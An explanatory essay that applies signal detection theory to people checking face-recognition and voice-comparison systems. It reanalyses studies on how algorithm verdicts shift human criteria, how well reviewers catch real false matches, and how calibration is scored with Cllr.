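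The best algorithms do better still. In August 2020 the leaders already had false non-match rates of 0.25% to 0.35% on visa photographs at the same false match rate (Biometric Update, *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) puts errors in NIST's evaluations at about 1 in 1,000, depending on conditions, with error rates roughly halving every two years in some tests. By August 2026 the leading algorithms were hard to tell apart on the older sets of photographs, and developers were competing more on difficult images and on differences between demographic groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*). In October NIST began requiring new entrants to meet a minimum one-to-one accuracy before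 they could join its database-search test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the demographic differences remained in the September 2026 results. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how each algorithm's two error rates vary with age, sex and race. A threshold that gives a false match rate of one in a million overall can give a much higher rate in a group whose non-mated pairs tend to receive higher scores. Accuracy is much lower on surveillance pictures, and harder to measure. The Federation of American Scientists describes how police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a program matched him to a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault someone else committed.

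## What an algorithm's verdict does to the person checking it

Border agencies and police forces usually require a person to check a face matcher's result. At an automated passport gate, for example, an officer watches for errors and handles the travellers the gate rejects. The officer knows the machine's result before judging the faces, unlike the forensic examiners whose independent ratings Phillips and colleagues averaged with an algorithm's scores.

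Knowing the algorithm's verdict could lower the officer's sensitivity, perhaps because they look less carefully at the faces. It could also shift the officer's criterion without changing sensitivity. In the face experiments below, the signal is again a same-person pair.

### Labels on pairs of faces

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with an on-screen label such as "same" or "different". People made more mistakes when the label was wrong. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

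Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation on 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs, leaving 343. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on paper, from +3 ("absolutely certain this is the same person") through 0 ("not sure") to −3 (absolutely certain they were different people). A control group of 120 saw only the faces. The other 223 also saw a label, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. The instructions told 120 of them that a person had made these decisions and 103 that a computer had.

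The questionnaire had two versions with opposite labels, so each label was wrong for about half of the volunteers who saw it. Howard and colleagues counted ratings of +1 or more as "same".

| Label | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .70 | .19 | 75% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | .72 | .25 | 73% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | .66 | .17 | 75% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

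The labels moved the criterion by 0.11 in either direction, and the confidence intervals for the two labels did not overlap. The intervals for d' overlapped, and the areas under the ROC curves differed by less than .02.

Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step along the rating scale, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person". That is true in the middle of the scale, where changing the label affected response bias about as much as moving the cut-off by one step, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step.

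The label had about the same effect whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer. Changing it from "different" to "same" raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points when the source was a person and 8.7 when it was a computer. Yet when asked about identifying people, 18% of volunteers distrusted other humans and 8% distrusted computers.

### Why percent correct cannot rule out inattention

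Overall accuracy was almost the same under both labels. The effect appears only when the answers are separated by whether the label was correct. Based on the rates in the table, volunteers were right on 77.5% of correctly labelled pairs and 70.5% of incorrectly labelled ones.

Either explanation could produce that gap. Volunteers would do well when the label was right and badly when it was wrong, whether they ignored the faces and copied the label or studied every face and used the label to decide close calls. Hit and false alarm rates help to distinguish these explanations. Widespread inattention would have narrowed the difference between the two rates under each label, but in the experiment they mostly rose and fell together.

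However, the experiment cannot rule out occasional copying. Suppose the volunteers copied the label on 7% of pairs and judged the rest exactly as the control group did. Their c would then match the observed values of 0.05 under "same" and 0.27 under "different", and d' would drop by only about 0.1. The confidence intervals extend about 0.15 either side of each d', so a drop that small could easily go unnoticed.

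### People working with an accurate system

Labels that are wrong half the time poorly represent the output of a modern face matcher. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five online experiments with systems of known accuracy and 608 untrained people in the UK. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer shown on the screen. A control group saw the word "offline" instead. In four of the experiments, the researchers told people exactly how accurate the system was. They also asked people to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

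The answers came from a real neural network, which had judged all 168 pairs correctly. To create errors, the researchers usually reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold. In the last experiment, they instead reversed its answers on pairs that people found either very easy or very hard.

| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
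| Very accurate | 97.6% (d' 3.96) | 75.5% (1.67) | 83.5% (2.34) |
| Very accurate, similarity score shown | 97.6% (3.96) | 76.2% (1.63) | 86.6% (2.52) |
| Accurate | 92.9% (2.93) | 76.6% (1.70) | 84.0% (2.28) |
| Accurate, but people not told how accurate | 92.9% (2.93) | 74.3% (1.55) | 81.2% (2.08) |
| Wrong only on pairs easy for people | 90.5% (2.62) | 75.3% (1.58) | 82.9% (2.27) |
| Wrong only on pairs hard for people | 90.5% (2.62) | 76.5% (1.67) | 83.1% (2.13) |
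| Poor | 54.8% (0.24) | 73.9% (1.51) | 73.6% (1.43) |

Every accurate system helped the people using it, but they never did as well as the system alone. The most accurate system was right on 82 of 84 pairs, while the people using it were right on about 70. They must therefore have overruled at least 12 of its correct answers, or about one in seven.

Participants also missed many of the system's errors. In the first experiment, when the system was wrong, their accuracy was 5 percentage points lower on same-person pairs and 15 points lower on different-person pairs than that of people judging those pairs alone. Wrong answers lowered accuracy even on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people judge correctly without help. For that reason, Carragher and Hancock had expected people to outperform the system whose errors were all on these pairs.

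The poor system did no measurable harm, even when that experiment was repeated with people who knew only that the system would be right on "most" trials, so they seem to have formed some idea of its quality as they went along.

To measure the computer's influence on the criterion, c, an analyst has to calculate it separately for each of the computer's answers, as Howard and colleagues did. The computer answered "same" and "different" equally often, so its effects on the average criterion largely cancelled out. In the first experiment, that average fell from 0.36 in the first half to 0.20 in the second, and by about as much in the control group as in the assisted group.

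The participants were online volunteers paid £2.50, and half of the pairs showed different people, a far larger share than at a border. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) reduced that share to 10% and used a real system's answers, all of which were correct. No participant reached 100% accuracy. People who saw only a yes or no were more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw a similarity score, although the two groups were equally accurate.

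### The two criteria of a rational observer

Some movement of the criterion is what a rational person should show. In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin set out a model in which the machine answers first and the person then chooses a criterion to suit that answer. A "yes" from a reliable machine makes a signal more likely, so the person should need less evidence to agree. After a "no" the person should need more. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the rule is

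best beta after an answer = P(non-signal | answer) / P(signal | answer)

This is the first section's rule for the best criterion, but it replaces the base rate with the probability of a signal given the machine's output.

The system that was 92.9% accurate was right on 39 of 42 same-person pairs and 39 of 42 different-person pairs, so the odds are 13 to 1 that any answer it gives is correct. After it answers "same", the best beta is therefore 1/13. The people who worked with this system had a d' of 1.70 on their own, so their best c after a "same" is ln(1/13) / 1.70 = −1.51. After a "different", it is +1.51.

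The table compares four ways of using the system. It assumes that the distributions are normal with equal spreads and that the person's errors are independent of the machine's.

| Strategy | c after "same" / "different" | Correct answers overruled | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the system | 0 / 0 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Make half the best shift | −0.75 / +0.75 | 5.5% | 54% | 91.6% |
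| Make the best shift | −1.51 / +1.51 | 0.9% | 25.5% | 93.8% |
| Always accept its answer | – | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |

Even the rational observer lets three-quarters of the system's errors through. Catching more would mean overruling more correct answers, and the system gives 13 correct answers for every error. In a study that counts only uncaught errors, sensible behaviour will therefore look like blind trust.

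In this example, a person can add at most about one percentage point, and someone who makes half the best shift does worse than someone who accepts every verdict from the algorithm. The possible gain is probably smaller in practice, because people and machines find some of the same pairs difficult. The correlation between people's accuracy and the network's similarity scores was .56 for same-person pairs and −.27 for different-person pairs.

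A human checker has an even smaller role at an airport. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency Frontex requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of different-person pairs and reject fewer than 5% of same-person pairs. For an officer with a d' of 1.70 checking a gate exactly at those limits, the best c after a "same" verdict is about −4, even if half of all travellers are impostors. With that c, the officer would catch fewer than one in a thousand of the gate's wrong acceptances.

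An agency can justify a stricter officer if admitting an impostor is much worse than delaying a genuine traveller. It may also expect the machine to make occasional blunders that any person would notice, which the normal curves don't account for.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means giving a machine's answer more weight than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less. By that standard, the volunteers in Maryland relied too much on their labels. The labels were wrong half the time, so they carried no information about the faces and should not have caused any shift.

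The volunteers didn't know that, though, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct. With a d' of 1.39, a shift of 0.11 is the right response to a label that is correct about 54% of the time. For a label that is correct 90% of the time, the right shift is 1.58. The useless labels swayed the volunteers only slightly, but responding the same way to a real face matcher would be severe under-reliance.

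Experiments with accurate machines mostly find that people shift their criterion too little. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had students decide whether images made of random dots were mostly orange (the signal) or mostly blue. The students knew that their computer aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each trial whether their own answer was right. Their average c was −0.54 after the aid answered "orange" and +0.60 after it answered "blue", about half the best values of −1.19 and +1.19. Their use of the aid did not noticeably improve when they earned points for correct answers or when they saw how strong the aid's evidence was.

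Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, varied the sensitivity of both the person and the machine. Sixty students inspected rectangles that stood for factory products. Defective products (the signal) tended to be longer. The researchers measured how much each student's cut-off differed between the machine's two answers.

| Person's d' | Machine's d' | Best gap | Actual gap | Best joint d' | Actual joint d' |
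|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The gap was too small in three of the four cases, and it fell short by far the most when a weak observer had a strong machine. Those students would have done better to copy the machine every time. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability.

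The face-matching results fit the same pattern. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the five UK experiments and compared people's performance with several models of how a person might use a machine's answer. People's performance came closest to that of the least efficient models tested.

### Shifting the criterion or copying the answer

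A small average shift could mean that people move their criterion too little, or that they ignore the machine on some trials and copy it on others. Bartlett and McCarley found that both models fitted their data almost equally well. They preferred the criterion model because the copying model worked only if people's rates of copying were spread evenly from never to always, which they thought implausible. Later experiments with numerical readings, in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), favoured a mixture of the two.

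The models make different predictions about confidence. Someone who moves a criterion will seldom give up an answer that rests on strong evidence, while someone who copies the algorithm at a fixed rate will give up firm answers as often as guesses.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) collected the data needed for this comparison in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants saw each of 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, answered, and rated their confidence. They then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, again well below the system's own accuracy.

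Estimates from the published counts suggest that people who were wrong at first switched to the system's correct answer in roughly two-thirds of cases when they had been guessing, under half when they had said "probably" and under a third when they had said "definitely". This pattern fits a moving criterion better than copying at a fixed rate, unless the people who guessed most also copied most.

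People did not switch much more readily when the system was right. When its correct answer contradicted theirs, they adopted it about half the time overall. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. This range is rough because the system made only six errors. The faces had also disappeared by the time the system's answer appeared, so people could not look again.

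The system improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points after a two-second view and 12 after a ten-second view. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that labels swayed people more when the faces wore masks. Both results are in the right direction according to the theory, since a person who can see less should give the machine more weight.

### Telling people about the machine's bias

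A machine's threshold also affects how much weight to give each of its answers. A lax threshold makes a "yes" less informative and a "no" more informative.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy adults searched sonar images for naval mines (the signal), and a target-recognition system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The system had a 12% false alarm rate and missed 22% of the mines at one setting, and had a 24% false alarm rate and missed 10% at the other. Its d' was about 2 at both. Before each block, half the participants learned which setting was in use and its false alarm rate.

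Half of the images contained a mine, so the laxer setting lowered the probability of a mine from 87% to 79% after an alarm and from 20% to 12% after no alarm. A rational observer would become stricter in both cases to compensate for the machine's more frequent alarms.

The uninformed participants instead became more willing to report mines. Their average c fell from 1.12 to 1.01 (the paper calls this measure beta but calculates it with the formula for c). The informed participants' average changed from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not significant. So knowing the false alarm rate seems to have stopped people from adopting the machine's bias. The informed group also trusted the machine more.

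Participants' sensitivity to mines was the same whether or not they knew the machine's setting. At the laxer setting, it was lower than in a later block without the machine. Participants were right on 84% of images in that unaided block, compared with 81% and 82% with the machine's help.

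## People reviewing false matches from four commercial face algorithms

The machine's errors in Carragher and Hancock's experiments were artificial, and false matches from a real algorithm may be harder to catch. A face matcher accepts two strangers as the same person only when it scores their faces as very similar, and such faces may also look similar to the person checking.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained people on real false matches from four commercial algorithms. The signal is again a same-person (mated) pair, so the reviewer's false alarm rate is the share of the algorithm's false matches that the reviewer also calls "same".

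### Choosing pairs by false match rate

Every face algorithm has its own scale for similarity. One might score a pair at 0.8 and another might score the same pair at 3,200, so a researcher can't collect equally difficult pairs by choosing those with the same score from each algorithm.

Edakoth and colleagues used false match rates instead. They ran each algorithm on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and found the thresholds at which it would accept 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million non-mated pairs. These four thresholds define three bands of scores. A false match rate depends only on how the algorithm ranks the non-mated pairs. Stretching the score scale moves the scores and the threshold together, so the same pairs stay above the threshold. Each band therefore covers the same share of every algorithm's ranking of non-mated pairs, whatever units the vendor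 uses.

From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring non-mated pairs, leaving out twins. The algorithms made about nine million comparisons in all, or a little over two million each, so only about two pairs per algorithm would score above the one-in-a-million threshold. The three pairs from the strictest band therefore ranked roughly third to fifth in similarity among an algorithm's non-mated pairs. Those from the middle band ranked around 24th, and those from the most lenient band around 226th.

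The researchers added three mated pairs per algorithm, choosing the lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold. Each reviewer judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, in random order and with no time limit, using a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. "Not sure" counted as "different". Reviewers never saw the algorithm's decision, which Howard and colleagues had found can sway a person's answer.

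### Accuracy in the three bands

| Algorithm's false match rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | .67 | .085 | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | .67 | .10 | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | .67 | .21 | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The two lenient bands were about equally difficult, with overlapping confidence intervals for d'. The strictest band was clearly harder, but people with no training still rejected about 80% of its false matches.

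The reviewers' detection rate fell from 91.5% to 79% in the strictest band, so the share they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. A statement in the paper's discussion that the detection rate dropped by more than half is incorrect.

### Why c fell although the cut-off may not have moved

Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c to mean that reviewers applied a less conservative criterion to pairs from the strictest band, but the rates can be explained without such a change.

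Recomputing the measures shows why. The mated pairs belong to no band, so the same hit rate of .67 goes into all three calculations. Since z(.67) is 0.44,

d' = 0.44 − z(F)

c = −(0.44 + z(F))/2

For the most lenient band, z(.085) is −1.37, which gives a d' of 1.81 and a c of 0.47. For the strictest, z(.21) is −0.81, which gives 1.25 and 0.18. These agree with the published values to within rounding. Combining the two formulas gives

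c = d'/2 − 0.44

So c had to fall by half as much as d' fell, whatever the reviewers were doing.

If the reviewers kept a single cut-off, 0.44 standard deviations below the mean of the mated pairs, c would still change between bands because it is measured from the midpoint between the mated and non-mated means. In the most lenient band, the non-mated mean is 1.81 below the mated mean, so the midpoint is 0.905 below it and the cut-off is about 0.46 above the midpoint. In the strictest band, the strangers look more alike, and the non-mated mean is only 1.24 below the mated mean. The midpoint is therefore 0.62 below the mated mean, and the same cut-off is only 0.18 above the midpoint.

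Reviewers could have applied a laxer criterion to the strictest band only if they could recognise which pairs came from it. The pairs were shuffled and the photographs were of similar quality, so the only clue was how much the two faces resembled each other, which was also the evidence reviewers were judging.

Memory researchers have argued over the same problem. Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, read students lists of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", then asked which words on a test had been on the lists. The signal was a word from a list. Students said that theme words missing from the lists, such as "sleep", had been on them 81% of the time, compared with 11% for unrelated new words. Sensitivity was similar for theme words and unrelated words, but measured bias was very different. Miller and Wolford concluded that the students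 had mostly lowered their criterion for theme words, and that few of the errors were false memories.

Wixted and Stretch (2000), in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, replied that a fixed criterion would produce the same numbers. If hearing related words makes every theme word feel more familiar, both distributions move up the scale and more of each lies above the criterion. A change in measured bias therefore does not show that the criterion moved, although moving the criterion would also change measured bias.

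They also described an experiment that could tell the difference. People studied red words five times each and blue words once, then took a test that mixed old and new words in both colours. Their false alarm rates were nearly the same, at .20 for red and .18 for blue, which suggests that they used one cut-off for both colours, even though they knew they had learned the red words better and could sensibly have demanded a stronger memory before accepting a red word. The hit rates were .82 for red and .58 for blue, and c was −0.03 for red and 0.36 for blue. Only the signal distribution moved in that experiment, whereas only the non-signal distribution moved in the face study.

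When c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, moving only one of them changes c even if the cut-off stays fixed, because the midpoint moves by half as much. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people judging line lengths in a visual illusion, and showed that c changes when the illusion shifts both distributions past a fixed cut-off. They add that c reflects decisions alone if only one distribution shifts, but this is wrong for a c measured from the midpoint.

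People can sometimes adjust their criterion from one item to the next. *Cue quality and criterion setting in recognition memory* reports that people were more willing to call a test item "old" when it was visibly degraded. Their false alarm rate rose while their hit rate stayed constant, which resembles the pattern in the face study. The shifts were smaller and less consistent in an experiment without feedback. However, people could see which test items were degraded, while nothing marked a face pair as coming from the strictest band.

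A reviewer who works at one strict threshold all day might still adapt their own criterion. Wixted and Stretch found that people changed their criterion between separate lists of well-learned and poorly learned words, but not within a mixed list. Testing this for faces would require separate groups of reviewers, each shown false matches from a single band and all shown the same mated pairs. A group that used a laxer criterion would have a higher hit rate.

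### Fewer false matches, each harder to catch

When an operator raises the threshold, the algorithm stops making the errors that people find easiest to catch. The remaining false matches are the closest lookalikes, so a reviewer is more likely to accept each one. Edakoth and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk in police work, where thresholds are strict and a single false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

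The total number of errors still falls. The table gives estimates for a million comparisons between strangers if a person like those in the study reviewed every match. The estimates use each band's false alarm rate for the false matches in that band, and the strictest band's rate for the one pair expected above the one-in-a-million threshold.

| Threshold's false match rate | False matches by the algorithm | Missed by the reviewer | Share missed |
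|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 21% |

Moving from the first threshold to the last cuts the algorithm's false matches by a factor of 100 and the errors that survive review by a factor of about 40. The stricter system is much safer overall, but reviewers catch a smaller share of its false matches. An agency that assumed its staff would catch 91% of false matches at any threshold would expect about one surviving error in the last row instead of two.

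These figures probably overstate the misses at each threshold, because the researchers tested the highest-scoring pairs in each band. They are also of little use for estimating misses at NIST's one-in-a-million threshold, because every false match at that setting would score higher than any non-mated pair in the study. The researchers had too few such pairs to test, and they expect people to do even worse on them.

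Reviewers also rejected a third of the mated pairs. If a reviewer's rejection overruled the algorithm, the system would lose those correct matches. The mated pairs tested were the lowest-scoring ones to pass the strictest threshold, so people would probably accept a larger share of ordinary mated pairs.

### Differences between the four algorithms

All four algorithms rejected at most 1% of mated pairs at every threshold in the study, so they would score about equally on an ordinary accuracy test. But reviewers could catch some algorithms' false matches more easily than others'. The table gives the results for the strictest band, with hit and false alarm rates recalculated from the published d' and c.

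| Algorithm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .63 | .16 | 1.31 | 0.32 |
| B | .68 | .24 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| C | .69 | .29 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| D | .68 | .17 | 1.44 | 0.25 |

Reviewers missed 29% of the false matches from algorithm C and 17% from algorithm D, and the two algorithms' confidence intervals for d' do not overlap. Edakoth and colleagues also describe reviewers as less conservative with C's pairs, but the same arithmetic explains most of that. Half of the 0.38 difference in d' is 0.19, which accounts for most of the 0.23 difference in c.

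The researchers suggest that agencies choosing which algorithm to buy should consider how easily people can catch its errors. An algorithm that relies on the same facial features as people do would tend to make errors that people also make, while reviewers could notice more of the errors from one that relies on different features. The idea is plausible and fits the results that Phillips and colleagues got from averaging.

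The evidence for ranking these four algorithms is much weaker, because each contributed only three non-mated pairs to the band. About 200 people judged each set, enough to measure how difficult those three pairs were, but three pairs are a very small sample of the false matches an algorithm would make in use. If two of C's pairs were as hard as D's, a third pair of close lookalikes that fooled just over half of the reviewers would account for the whole gap. The order of the algorithms also changed between bands. D had the highest d' in the strictest band but tied with C for the lowest in the most lenient one.

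### What a human d' means when a machine picks the cases

The reviewers' d' of 1.24 in the strictest band measures their performance on a few very unusual pairs of strangers. Many randomly chosen pairs of strangers would differ in age, sex or race, so d' would be far higher. A human d' from pairs that an algorithm selected is therefore not comparable with the algorithm's own d' on a general test.

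It would also be unfair to compare people and algorithms on the 12 selected pairs. At the one-in-1,000 threshold, each algorithm accepts all 12, so its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 1. It would be right on 25% of the pairs, compared with about 82% for the reviewers. But every mated pair in the set scored higher than every non-mated pair, so the algorithm's AUC on these pairs would be 1. Both results follow from how the researchers chose the pairs. The study can be used to estimate how many of an algorithm's false matches people would catch, but not whether people or algorithms are better at comparing faces. It also can't show whether people would correctly accept mated pairs that an algorithm wrongly rejects, because it included none.

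The reviewers may have looked more vigilant than they would be at work, because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people and real impostors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only 10% were. The same shift in the strictest band, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, would raise the share of false matches missed from 21% to about 45%.

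All the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, unlike most surveillance pictures. None of the reviewers had training in comparing faces, and forensic examiners would probably catch more false matches. The study used only 39 different pairs, 6 of them mated.

Each person saw only three pairs from each band, too few to calculate an individual d', so the researchers pooled everyone's answers. Pooling can lower d' when people have different criteria. For example, two reviewers who each have a d' of 2, one with a c of +0.5 and the other with a c of −0.5, have a pooled d' of 1.77. Pooling also hides differences in skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi in which algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest on face recognition tests. Since people vary widely in that ability, an agency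 could gain a good deal by testing reviewers before giving them the job.

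## Listeners against an automatic voice comparison system

A court that hears evidence about a voice needs to know which conclusion the evidence supports and how strongly. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) asked 169 untrained listeners to listen to pairs of recordings and state how strong the evidence was, then compared their answers with those of an automatic system. The signal is a pair of recordings of the same speaker. None of the listeners did better than the system.

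The comparison matters because common-law courts admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury decide something better than they could alone. Some courts have assumed that anyone can compare voices. In *United States v Arce-Lopez*, for example, the court excluded a voice expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to do the job. At an appeal hearing in Ontario, a lawyer asked one of the researchers, Geoffrey Morrison, why the judge could not simply listen to the recordings.

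### The recordings and the answers

The researchers paired recordings of Australian men and added noise and distortion to match a real case. One recording in each pair resembled a landline call with people talking in the background, and the other resembled an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds. Thirty-one pairs had the same speaker and 30 had different speakers.

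The listeners were 53 Australians, 61 people from the United States and Canada, and 55 Spanish speakers from Spain, Mexico and Chile. They took part online and could replay the recordings. All had a university degree, because they were standing in for a judge who listens alone.

For each pair, listeners filled in a number in one of two sentences. In the first, the number was how many times more likely the properties of the voices were if the speaker was the same than if the speakers were different. The second sentence reversed the comparison. The number had to be at least 1, and the instructions deliberately suggested no particular values. A 5 in the first sentence counted as a likelihood ratio of 5, and a 5 in the second as 1/5.

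Beta is the likelihood ratio at the criterion, whereas the listeners gave a likelihood ratio for the evidence they heard. A yes or no shows only which side of the criterion the evidence fell on, while a likelihood ratio also shows how strongly the evidence favours one answer.

The automatic system, E3FS3, uses a neural network to turn each recording into a list of numbers. A statistical model compares two lists and produces a score, which a final step converts into a likelihood ratio. The researchers fitted that final step to recordings made under the same conditions, leaving out the speakers being compared.

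### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The researchers scored the answers with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which Brümmer and du Preez (2006) set out in *Application independent evaluation of speaker detection*. With LR for the stated likelihood ratio, the formula is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

A same-speaker pair adds a small penalty if the stated ratio is high and a large one if it is low, and the reverse holds for a different-speaker pair. Someone who answers 1 every time gets a penalty of log₂(2), or 1, for every pair, so a Cllr of 1 means the answers carry no useful information. Perfect performance would be 0, which an observer can approach by giving ratios further and further from 1 in the right direction. Cllr has no upper limit, and a court would do better to ignore answers that score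 above 1.

Suppose three witnesses each judge five same-speaker and five different-speaker pairs. Each makes one error, calling a same-speaker pair different.

| Witness | Strength stated when right | Strength stated when wrong | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Moderate | 10 | 10 | 0.47 |
| Moderate with one overconfident error | 10 | 1,000 | 1.12 |

The third witness's penalty is log₂(1.1), or 0.14, for each correct answer and log₂(1,001), or 9.97, for the error. Compared with answering 1 every time, the nine correct answers lower the total penalty by 7.8, but the error raises it by 9.0. This witness therefore scores worse than one who gives no information, despite being right 90% of the time.

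### Results for individual listeners

The system's Cllr was 0.42, and the best listener's was 0.51. More than half of the listeners scored 1 or higher.

| Listeners | Number | Cllr of 1 or more | Leaned towards "different", relative to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 30 | 48 |
| North American | 61 | 33 | 57 |
| Spanish-speaking | 55 | 41 | 50 |

The system also judged a higher percentage of pairs correctly than any listener did, reaching 87% if a ratio above 1 counts as "same".

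Another 57 North Americans saw the system's likelihood ratio for each pair, along with results from tests of its accuracy. They did much better than listeners without this help, but the best of them had a Cllr of 0.43, slightly worse than the system's. One person judged 89% of the pairs correctly, about one pair more than the system. Carragher and Hancock found the same pattern with faces.

Most listeners leaned towards "different speakers", which corresponds to a positive c. Basu and colleagues first suspected that the recordings caused this, since a phone call and an echoing room make the same person's voice sound different. Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested this in the second part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*. They warned one new group of listeners about the effect and gave other groups clean versions of the same speech. The warning made no difference. With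 clean recordings, listeners made fewer errors but leaned towards "different speakers" at least as strongly as before.

The system improved more than the listeners did. On clean recordings, its Cllr was 0.10, compared with 0.23 for the best listener. The difference in errors was small, with the system making one error in 58 pairs and the most accurate listener making two.

### Discrimination and calibration

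A poor Cllr can come from poor discrimination, where the observer cannot reliably tell same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs, or from poor calibration, where the observer tells them apart well but misstates the strength of the evidence.

One listener almost always entered 100, in whichever sentence seemed right, and had a Cllr of 2.29. Another always entered 2 and had a Cllr of 0.93. These Cllr values imply that both listeners were wrong on about 34% of the pairs. If their errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, each had a d' of about 0.8. They were equally good at telling voices apart, and nearly all of the difference in Cllr came from the number they chose.

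An observer who is right about twice as often as wrong should state a ratio of about 2, so the second listener was almost perfectly calibrated, while the first overstated the evidence by a factor of about 50.

To separate the two faults in general, an analyst replaces the observer's stated ratios with the ones that best fit the true answers, while keeping the observer's answers in the same order. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) describes this as the best recalibration that never reverses the order. The Cllr of the new ratios is the discrimination loss, or Cllr-min. Subtracting it from the original Cllr gives the calibration loss. For the listener who entered 100, the discrimination loss is about 0.93 and the calibration loss about 1.36.

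Neither AUC nor a d' calculated from yes/no answers can reveal poor calibration. A listener who multiplied every likelihood ratio by 50 would keep the same AUC, and d' doesn't use the stated strengths. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a listener who always answers 1 has no calibration loss but gives the court no information.

Signal detection theory also gives the strengths that an observer should state. If the two distributions are normal with equal spreads, then

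ln(LR) = d' × (distance of the evidence above the midpoint)

Better observers should give stronger answers. When the evidence lies one standard deviation above the midpoint, an observer with a d' of 1 should give a likelihood ratio of 2.7, and an observer with a d' of 3 should give 20. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) shows that if calibrated log-likelihood-ratios are normally distributed for one kind of pair, they must also be normally distributed for the other, with the same spread and a mean equal in size but opposite in sign.

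Under this model, the Cllr of a perfectly calibrated observer depends only on d'. It is about 0.84 for a d' of 1, 0.51 for a d' of 2 and 0.24 for a d' of 3. The system's Cllr of 0.42 corresponds to a d' of 2.3. An observer with that d' and a neutral criterion would be right on about 87% of pairs. The system was also right on 87%, which suggests it was well calibrated for these recordings.

### Why a court needs calibration

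A border gate operator can manage without calibrated scores, because a threshold chosen by its false match rate works in any units. But a court usually has one pair of recordings and one stated strength of evidence, which it has to combine with the other evidence in the case, so calibration matters.

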